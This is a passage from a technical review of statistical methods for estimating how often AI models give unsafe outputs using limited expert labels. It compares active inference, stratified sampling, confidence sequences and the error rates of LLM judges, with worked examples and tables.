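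*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Brawand, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) did include one. The method uses several judges that differ in price and quality. For each item, it selects which judges to consult, the weights for their predictions and the probability of collecting a human label. The tests ran 1,175 trials in total, across synthetic data, discharge summaries written by a language model, income data and bank marketing data.

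| Method | Average reduction in interval width, compared with random labels |
|---|---|
| New method, two predictors | 20.2% |
| New method, expensive predictor only | 14.9% |
| ASI, expensive predictor | 12.8% |
| Stratified PPI, expensive predictor | 10.8% |
| Stratified PPI, cheap predictor | 4.7% |
| ASI, cheap predictor | 4.3% |

With one predictor, ASI and the stratified method performed about equally well, consistent with the October 2026 results. The new method has a larger lead over stratified PPI, but that lead shrinks by more than half when it uses only the expensive predictor. The budget also excludes the labels that Brawand and colleagues used to calibrate the method beforehand. An evaluator limited to 400 labels would have to take the calibration labels from those 400. Combining several judges may still help, but a stratified design could also do this by grouping outputs on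 a combined score.

### Stopping whenever the answer is clear

Adaptive grading may also require fewer labels, because the evaluator can stop once the confidence interval is narrow enough. Ordinary confidence intervals lose their guarantee under this rule, because an evaluator who checks after every label has many chances to stop on a misleading result. A confidence sequence remains valid whenever the evaluator stops, because it is a series of intervals that all contain the true value at once with, say, 95% probability.

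Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, construct one from bets. For each candidate failure rate $\mu$, imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that $\mu$ is wrong. After output $t$, the gambler's money is multiplied by $1 + \beta S_t(\mu)$, where $\beta$ is the size of the bet and $S_t(\mu)$ is proportional to

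$$m_t - \mu + \frac{\xi_t}{\pi_t}(y_t - m_t)$$

Here $m_t$ is a prediction of the label based on judge scores and earlier labels. If $\mu$ is the true rate, this averages zero and the game is fair. The chance that a gambler in a fair game ever turns one dollar into 20 is at most 5%. The 95% confidence sequence therefore consists of all candidate rates against which the gambler has not yet reached 20 dollars. (The actual method averages over many bet sizes and learns how strongly to weight the prediction.)

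The method grades outputs with a probability proportional to $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the human label given what the judges reveal. If no probability reaches its upper or lower limit, the variance per output falls below that of uniform grading by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\sigma)}{\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of outputs that people grade. For the invented judge and 400 labels from 10,000 outputs, this amounts to a reduction of about 40%. Neyman allocation over the flagged and unflagged groups has the same advantage over proportional sampling. In theory, then, neither design is better here, and the practical difference lies in how well each one learns $\sigma$.

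On Chatbot Arena, Gao and colleagues needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval width of ten percentage points, 21% fewer than the roughly 1,100 needed with the strongest baseline, robust ASI. But in the October 2026 replays, robust ASI had an MSE about 18% higher than the stratified reference on the Chatbot Arena battles. If that gap carried over to Gao and colleagues' test, most of the reduction in labels would disappear against a stratified baseline.

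Being able to stop at any time also requires more labels. If the evaluator fixes the number in advance, an ordinary 95% interval of the same width needs at most 385 random labels. An evaluator who has already paid for 400 labels and will use them all gains nothing from a confidence sequence. A confidence sequence is more useful for continuous monitoring, or when a clear early result would settle whether to release a model.

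### Uniform selection holds its own

*Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (Sfyraki and Wang, 2026) re-examines ASI when items arrive one at a time. The original experiments gave equal weight to uncertainty-based and uniform selection. Sfyraki and Wang reran the public code on a survey of political approval and found slightly narrower intervals when they used uniform selection alone. On two other real datasets and a synthetic one, uniform selection gave intervals that were comparable and often narrower.

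They also prove that when a rule sets the selection probability without using information about the current item, a standard algorithm for learning the rule ends up at the highest probability the budget allows and stays there. This is unsurprising, because more labels always reduce variance under such a rule. The theorem does not cover rules that use information about the current item, as ASI does, so the case against those rules depends on the experiments.

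In the experiments, both the original rule and the new one beat a third method that selected uniformly but never retrained its predictor. The new rule also soon selected uniformly, so its advantage over the third method must have come largely from retraining. With only the third method for comparison, we would have wrongly attributed that gain to the selection rule. The formula from Gao and colleagues may explain why selection contributed so little. If labels are about equally uncertain for every item, $\mathrm{Var}(\sigma)$ is small, and errors in estimating $\sigma$ can easily outweigh the benefit of adaptive selection.

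### How far the baselines explain the disagreement

| Study | Main baseline | Result against that baseline |
|---|---|---|
| *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* | Proportional sampling in ten score groups | Robust ASI better for 4 of 19 systems |
| Angelopoulos and colleagues | Expensive labels only | About 60% lower cost in the best-known case |
| Brawand and colleagues | Random labels, with stratified PPI as one competitor | Intervals 20% narrower, compared with 11% for stratified PPI |
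| Gao and colleagues | Robust ASI | 21% fewer labels |
| Sfyraki and Wang | Uniform selection with a retrained predictor | No consistent gain |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. The largest gains are over methods that ignore the judge's scores, and they shrink when the baseline also uses those scores. "Stratified" can also refer to different methods. Unell and colleagues tested a method for measuring how well a judge agrees with people, and it had 18.7% less error than random selection and also beat stratified sampling. But their stratified sample took equal numbers of items from each judge score to estimate a correlation, so the result has little bearing on estimating a weighted failure rate.

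The choice of baseline does not explain all of the gains, because the 49.5% reduction from unequal allocation is measured against the stratified reference itself. Unequal allocation may also matter more in safety grading than it did in these replays. People accepted 71% of the best question-answering system's answers, so labels varied in many of its groups, but in a pool with a 2% failure rate, labels in most groups would hardly vary.

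With the invented judge and 400 labels, random sampling has a standard error of 0.70 percentage points. Proportional sampling, which puts 17 labels on flagged outputs and the rest on unflagged ones, lowers it to 0.62. Neyman allocation puts 85 labels on flagged outputs and lowers it to 0.48. Using the midpoint, 51 labels, gives 0.49. This achieves nearly all of the gain in a single round of grading and leaves 349 labels for the outputs that the judge considers safe.

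## Rare failures, disagreeing graders and judges that miss harm

There is an 11% chance that those 349 labeled outputs include none of the 60 unsafe ones that the invented judge misses. The estimated failure rate would then depend entirely on the flagged outputs and would average 1.4% instead of 2%.

### What safe labels rule out

If a share $p$ of a group's outputs is unsafe, the chance that $n$ random labels all come back safe is about $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest failure rate that the labels still allow at 95% confidence:

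$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 outputs look safe, and 100 random labels from that group find no failures. The group's failure rate could still be 3%. That would add 2.4 percentage points to the pool's failure rate, more than the entire 2% in the running example.

A single unsafe label in the safe-looking group also changes the estimate a lot. With 100 labels for the group's 8,000 outputs, each label stands for 80 outputs, so one failure adds 0.8 percentage points to the estimate. If the other 2,000 outputs get the remaining 300 labels, a failure among them adds only 0.07 points. The table shows how the effect of one failure changes with the number of labels in the safe-looking group.

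| Labels in the group of 8,000 | Highest group rate if all are safe | Same, in points of the pool's rate | Points added by one failure | Chance of finding none if 0.5% are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 11.1 | 4.0 | 90% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 4.7 | 1.6 | 78% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 2.4 | 0.8 | 61% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.2 | 0.4 | 37% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 0.8 | 0.27 | 22% |

In the last column, the group contains 40 unsafe outputs, and its true contribution is 0.4 points. With 20 labels, the evaluator would estimate that contribution as zero in nine samples out of ten and as at least 4 points in the tenth. The estimates are right on average, although no single sample gives one close to the true value.

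This is why a minimum share of the labels has to go to prompts that look safe, whatever the surrogate predicts. The evaluator can work out the share from the claim they want to make. Ruling out more than one point of hidden failures takes about 240 labels from this group, all of them safe. Ruling out more than half a point takes about 480, which is more than the whole budget. Mixing 10% uniform selection into an adaptive rule guarantees only 32 labels in the group on average, and even if all 32 were safe, the group could still contribute 7 points of hidden failures. The bound also requires the prompts to be chosen at random, so those that an acquisition function picked from the group do not count towards it.

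### How often judges miss harm

Whether a group looks safe depends on the judge. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) checked GPT-4o-mini as a judge of replies to harmful requests. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies that the judge had called safe and 100 that it had called unsafe, without seeing its verdicts. The judge agreed with the human labels on 93% of the replies. Of the 14 disagreements, 13 were unsafe replies that the judge had called safe.

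Of the replies the judge passed, 13% were unsafe, while 1% of those it flagged were safe. When the judge flags few outputs in a pool, the unsafe replies it misses matter far more than the safe ones it flags. If it flagged 10% of a pool and these error rates held, the true failure rate would be about 22%. The 13% is probably too high for a well-trained target model, since the sample included replies from models without safety training.

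Kumar and colleagues say their measured harm rates are slightly too low and argue that the judge's errors make their training method look less effective than it is. That follows if the judge misses the same share of unsafe replies from every model. If instead 13% of the replies it passes are unsafe for every model, the reported drop from 23.5% to 9.9% becomes a smaller one, from 33.2% to 21.5%. The audit reports only errors pooled across models, so we can't tell which assumption is closer to the truth. In the same audit, Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with the human labels on 82% of replies, compared with 91% for Claude Haiku 4.5, so a newer judge isn't necessarily more accurate.

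*IndicSafe* reports agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of items on which two graders agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. The judge, GPT-4o, had a kappa of about 0.64 with human annotators, ranging from 0.57 in Nepali to 0.69 in Hindi. The annotators' kappa with one another was 0.67, so by this measure the judge agreed with them almost as much as another person would.

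But kappa does not show whether a judge more often misses harm or flags harmless outputs. In a separate check of 400 outputs, *IndicSafe* found 33 unsafe outputs that the judge had labelled safe and 15 harmless ones that it had labelled unsafe. Kappa also depends on the mix of safe and unsafe outputs. The GPT-4o-mini audit gives a kappa of 0.86 on its balanced sample, but the same error rates would give 0.57 in a pool where the judge flagged 10% of outputs.

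### What missed failures do to selection

A surrogate that relies on judge scores assigns a low failure probability to failures the judge missed, so a rule based on its predictions seldom selects them. In the previous section's variance formula for ASI, a failure with a judge score of zero adds variance in proportion to $1/\pi - 1$, where $\pi$ is the chance that it is sent to an expert. Under random sampling of 400 outputs, $\pi$ is 4% and this factor is 24. If the selection rule lowers $\pi$ to 1%, the factor rises to 99.

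If the evaluator trusts the invented judge and sends experts 304 flagged outputs but only 96 of the 9,566 the judge passed, the 60 missed failures alone produce a standard error of 0.77 points, compared with 0.70 for random sampling without a judge. Overconfident scores did similar damage to the allocations in the previous section, but here the error comes from the failures that the evaluation is supposed to find.

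More rounds of grading may not correct the problem. If most labels come from flagged outputs, the surrogate is trained on few unflagged ones, and the EIG of a missed failure can stay at zero.

One remedy is to group outputs by the judge's reliability as well as by its score. Kim gives an example with two groups of 500 items, where the judge explains 80% of the variance of human ratings in one group and 30% in the other. The smallest design that matches the precision of 200 human ratings uses 33 ratings from the first group and 61 from the second. Such designs saved at most 12.9% of the labels compared with using one sampling rate for all items, and only when the judge's quality differed greatly between groups. For a multilingual pool, the *IndicSafe* figures would justify some extra labels in Nepali, but probably not many.

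### Estimating the judge's error rates

An evaluator can also estimate the judge's error rates and the failure rate together. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, do this by maximum likelihood, which chooses the values that make the observed data most probable. Let $p$ be the failure rate, $t$ the share of unsafe outputs that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of safe outputs that it wrongly flags. The judge then flags a share $s = pt + (1-p)f$ of all outputs, and the log-likelihood is

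$$\begin{aligned}
\ell ={}& n_{11}\log(pt) + n_{10}\log\big(p(1-t)\big) + n_{01}\log\big((1-p)f\big) \\
&+ n_{00}\log\big((1-p)(1-f)\big) + m_1\log s + m_0\log(1-s)
\end{aligned}$$

The $n$ terms count the outputs labelled by both an expert and the judge, with the expert's label first and 1 meaning unsafe. Of the outputs that only the judge labelled, it flagged $m_1$ and passed $m_0$. The outputs that experts label must be a random sample, because if experts saw mostly flagged outputs, the judge would appear to catch more failures than it does.

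The method, constrained maximum likelihood, limits $t$ and $f$ to ranges that are plausible given the expert labels. By default, each range is a 75% credible interval, which contains the true rate with 75% posterior probability. Suppose experts label 400 randomly chosen outputs and find eight unsafe, of which the judge caught six, and 392 safe, of which it flagged 12. The interval is then 53% to 86% for $t$ and 2.3% to 4.3% for $f$.

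When failures are rare, the narrow interval for $f$ matters more than the wide one for $t$. Shen and colleagues prove that, for small errors in fixed values of the two rates, an error in $t$ biases the estimate $p/(1-p)$ times as much as an equal error in $f$. At a 2% failure rate, an error in $f$ therefore biases the estimate about 49 times as much as an equal error in $t$. With the invented judge and 400 labels, assuming a false-alarm rate of 4% instead of 3% would lower the estimated failure rate by about 1.2 percentage points. The same one-point error in $t$ would shift it by less than 0.03 percentage points.

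By their variance formulas, an evaluator who knew both of the judge's rates exactly would have a standard error of 0.28 points, compared with 0.62 for one who had to learn them from the same 400 labels. Proportional stratification also gives 0.62. Using a fixed value for $f$ beats learning it only if that value is within about 0.46 points of the truth, and 392 safe labels determine $f$ only to within about 0.9 points. Labels from earlier evaluations could give a more precise estimate, since safe outputs are plentiful, but the judge may raise false alarms at a different rate on a new model's outputs.

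In tests on SafeRLHF, a dataset for training safer chatbots, the constrained method had about 9% lower mean squared error than the best unstratified methods. A version with separate error rates for outputs grouped by the judge's confidence reduced it by more than 30% when labels were few. But unsafe replies are probably common in that test. Kumar and colleagues' judge labeled 82% of even the preferred replies in a version of the dataset unsafe. At a 2% failure rate, many groups would contain no unsafe labels, and the default interval for $t$ in such a group would run from 12.5% to 87.5%.

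### A new prompt, a second output or a second grader

So far each label has covered a different output. An evaluator could instead use some labels to get a second grader's opinion on the same output, or to grade another output for the same prompt. Grading another output helps only if the goal is to predict how often the target model will fail when people send these prompts again.

*Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Longjohn, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that repeated outputs can reveal harmful prompts that a model does not refuse reliably. GPT-4o mini refused 98 of 100 harmful prompts when it always chose its most probable next word. With 50 randomly generated outputs per prompt, the most probable number of prompts with a refusal rate above 95% was 94. The researchers treat each prompt's refusal rate as unknown, start with a beta prior (a flexible distribution for rates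 between 0 and 1), and update that distribution after each output. They assume that a given output always gets the same label and leave disagreement between graders to future work.

Adding that disagreement splits the variance of a single label into three parts. One comes from differences between prompts, one from differences between outputs to the same prompt, and one from differences between graders of the same output. With $n$ prompts, $m$ outputs per prompt and $k$ graders per output, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

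$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{output}}}{nm} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{grader}}}{nmk}$$

Suppose 5% of prompts are risky, half of the outputs to a risky prompt are dangerous, and 80% of experts would call a dangerous output unsafe. No other output gets an unsafe label. The failure rate is then 2%, and the variance of a single label is the sum of 0.0076 from differences between prompts, 0.0080 from differences between outputs to the same prompt, and 0.0040 from disagreement between experts.

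| Use of 400 labels | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 400 prompts, one output each, one grader | 0.70 points |
| 200 prompts, two outputs each, one grader | 0.82 |
| 200 prompts, one output each, two graders | 0.94 |

Labeling a new prompt is better than labeling a second output from the same prompt because it averages out all three kinds of variation. This is true however the variation is split among the three, as long as every label costs the same and there are prompts left to grade. The prompts in the pool already exist. If new ones had to be prepared, perhaps by a specialist, a second output per prompt would be worthwhile in this example only if preparing a prompt cost more than about 1.3 times as much as a label.

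Repeated outputs are more useful for learning which prompts can fail. Longjohn and colleagues tested an adaptive method that next runs the prompt expected to most reduce uncertainty about how many prompts exceed a threshold. This worked better than taking prompts in turn when measuring which of two models' answers a judge preferred. It gave no significant advantage for refusals, where the model refused most prompts nearly every time and all the methods resampled much the same prompts. Most pools of safety prompts are probably more like the refusal case.

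Half the rate at which two graders disagree about the same output is an estimate of $\sigma^2_{\text{grader}}$. In the example, they would disagree about only 0.8% of random outputs, so double-grading 40 of them would probably reveal no disagreements. It makes more sense to double-grade mostly suspicious outputs and weight the results by group.

Additional graders can also catch mistakes, which matter more when failures are rare. If experts mistakenly mark 1% of safe outputs as unsafe, a true failure rate of 2% will be measured as almost 3%. A majority vote among three experts whose mistakes are independent would remove nearly all of this error. But a majority vote would also change what the failure rate means. An output that one expert in ten considers unsafe counts as 0.1 failures on average with single grading, but only 0.028 with a majority vote. The evaluator should therefore choose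 which definition of the failure rate to use before grading starts.

Differences in strictness are easier to handle. Suppose the failure rates that different experts would report for the same pool have a standard deviation of half a point. If one expert grades all 400 outputs, the total error rises from 0.70 to 0.86 points, and more labels from that expert would not remove the increase. Dividing the outputs at random among four experts reduces the error to 0.74 points without any extra labels.

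### SEED-SET and the missing experiment

*SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies Bayesian experimental design to the ethical testing of autonomous systems, such as drones and power-grid controllers. It searches for the scenarios that matter most to a stakeholder. Its surrogate model links two Gaussian processes. One predicts measurable outcomes, such as cost, from a scenario's description. The other predicts how a stakeholder would value those outcomes, and is trained on choices between pairs of scenarios.

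The selection rule adds three terms:

$$V(x) = I(g_x; y) + \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[I(h_y; z) + \mathbb{E}[h_y]\big]$$

$I(g_x; y)$ is the expected information about $g$, the link from scenario $x$ to outcomes $y$. $I(h_y; z)$ is the expected information that a judgement $z$ gives about $h$, the stakeholder's valuation of those outcomes. The last term is the expected valuation, which steers the search towards scenarios that the stakeholder cares about.

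In the power-grid test, a scenario is a set of 40 numbers that specify where to install local energy sources and how to set them. The stakeholder puts service to neglected areas first and cost second. In the fire-rescue test, a drone decides whether to spray burning buildings with a toxic retardant, and the goal is to find scenarios with high chemical damage and a high risk of the fire spreading. A third test concerns traffic routes near schools and crowds of pedestrians. In all three tests, the full method found higher-scoring scenarios than random selection or a single Gaussian process did. The paper reports that the method found up to twice as many optimal test cases as the baselines.

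The fire-rescue test also compared versions of the rule that used different terms. The expected valuation alone worked better than the two information terms alone, and all three together worked best. Information gain therefore helped, but mainly when added to a direct search for high-scoring cases.

GPT-4o made the comparisons in place of human stakeholders, following priorities the researchers wrote into its instructions. A simple formula, such as the priority score minus half the cost, roughly reproduced its preferences. Results changed little with other prompts and other OpenAI models, but this shows only that several models can apply the same stated rule. Experts judging a reply about drug doses have no such formula and may disagree about what matters.

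The two-part surrogate could still be useful for safety labels. One part could predict facts about a reply, such as how far a dose exceeds the safe limit and whether the reply includes a warning, and the other could predict the expert's verdict from those facts. Parashar and colleagues assume that the list of relevant outcomes is complete, and acknowledge that testing can be inaccurate when outcomes are missing. Their search also favours high-scoring scenarios without recording selection probabilities, so it cannot provide a failure rate.

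None of the experiments described above used EIG or D-optimality to choose outputs for expert safety labels and then checked the resulting failure rate. BAL-PM used EIG with human labels, but people were comparing summaries. Researchers could run a first test without new labels by hiding the 3,000 human labels from *IndicSafe*, letting each method reveal 400, and comparing the estimates with the result from all 3,000. The benchmark's judge rated about 19% of its outputs unsafe, so researchers would also have to remove most of the unsafe ones to test the methods at a rate near 2%.
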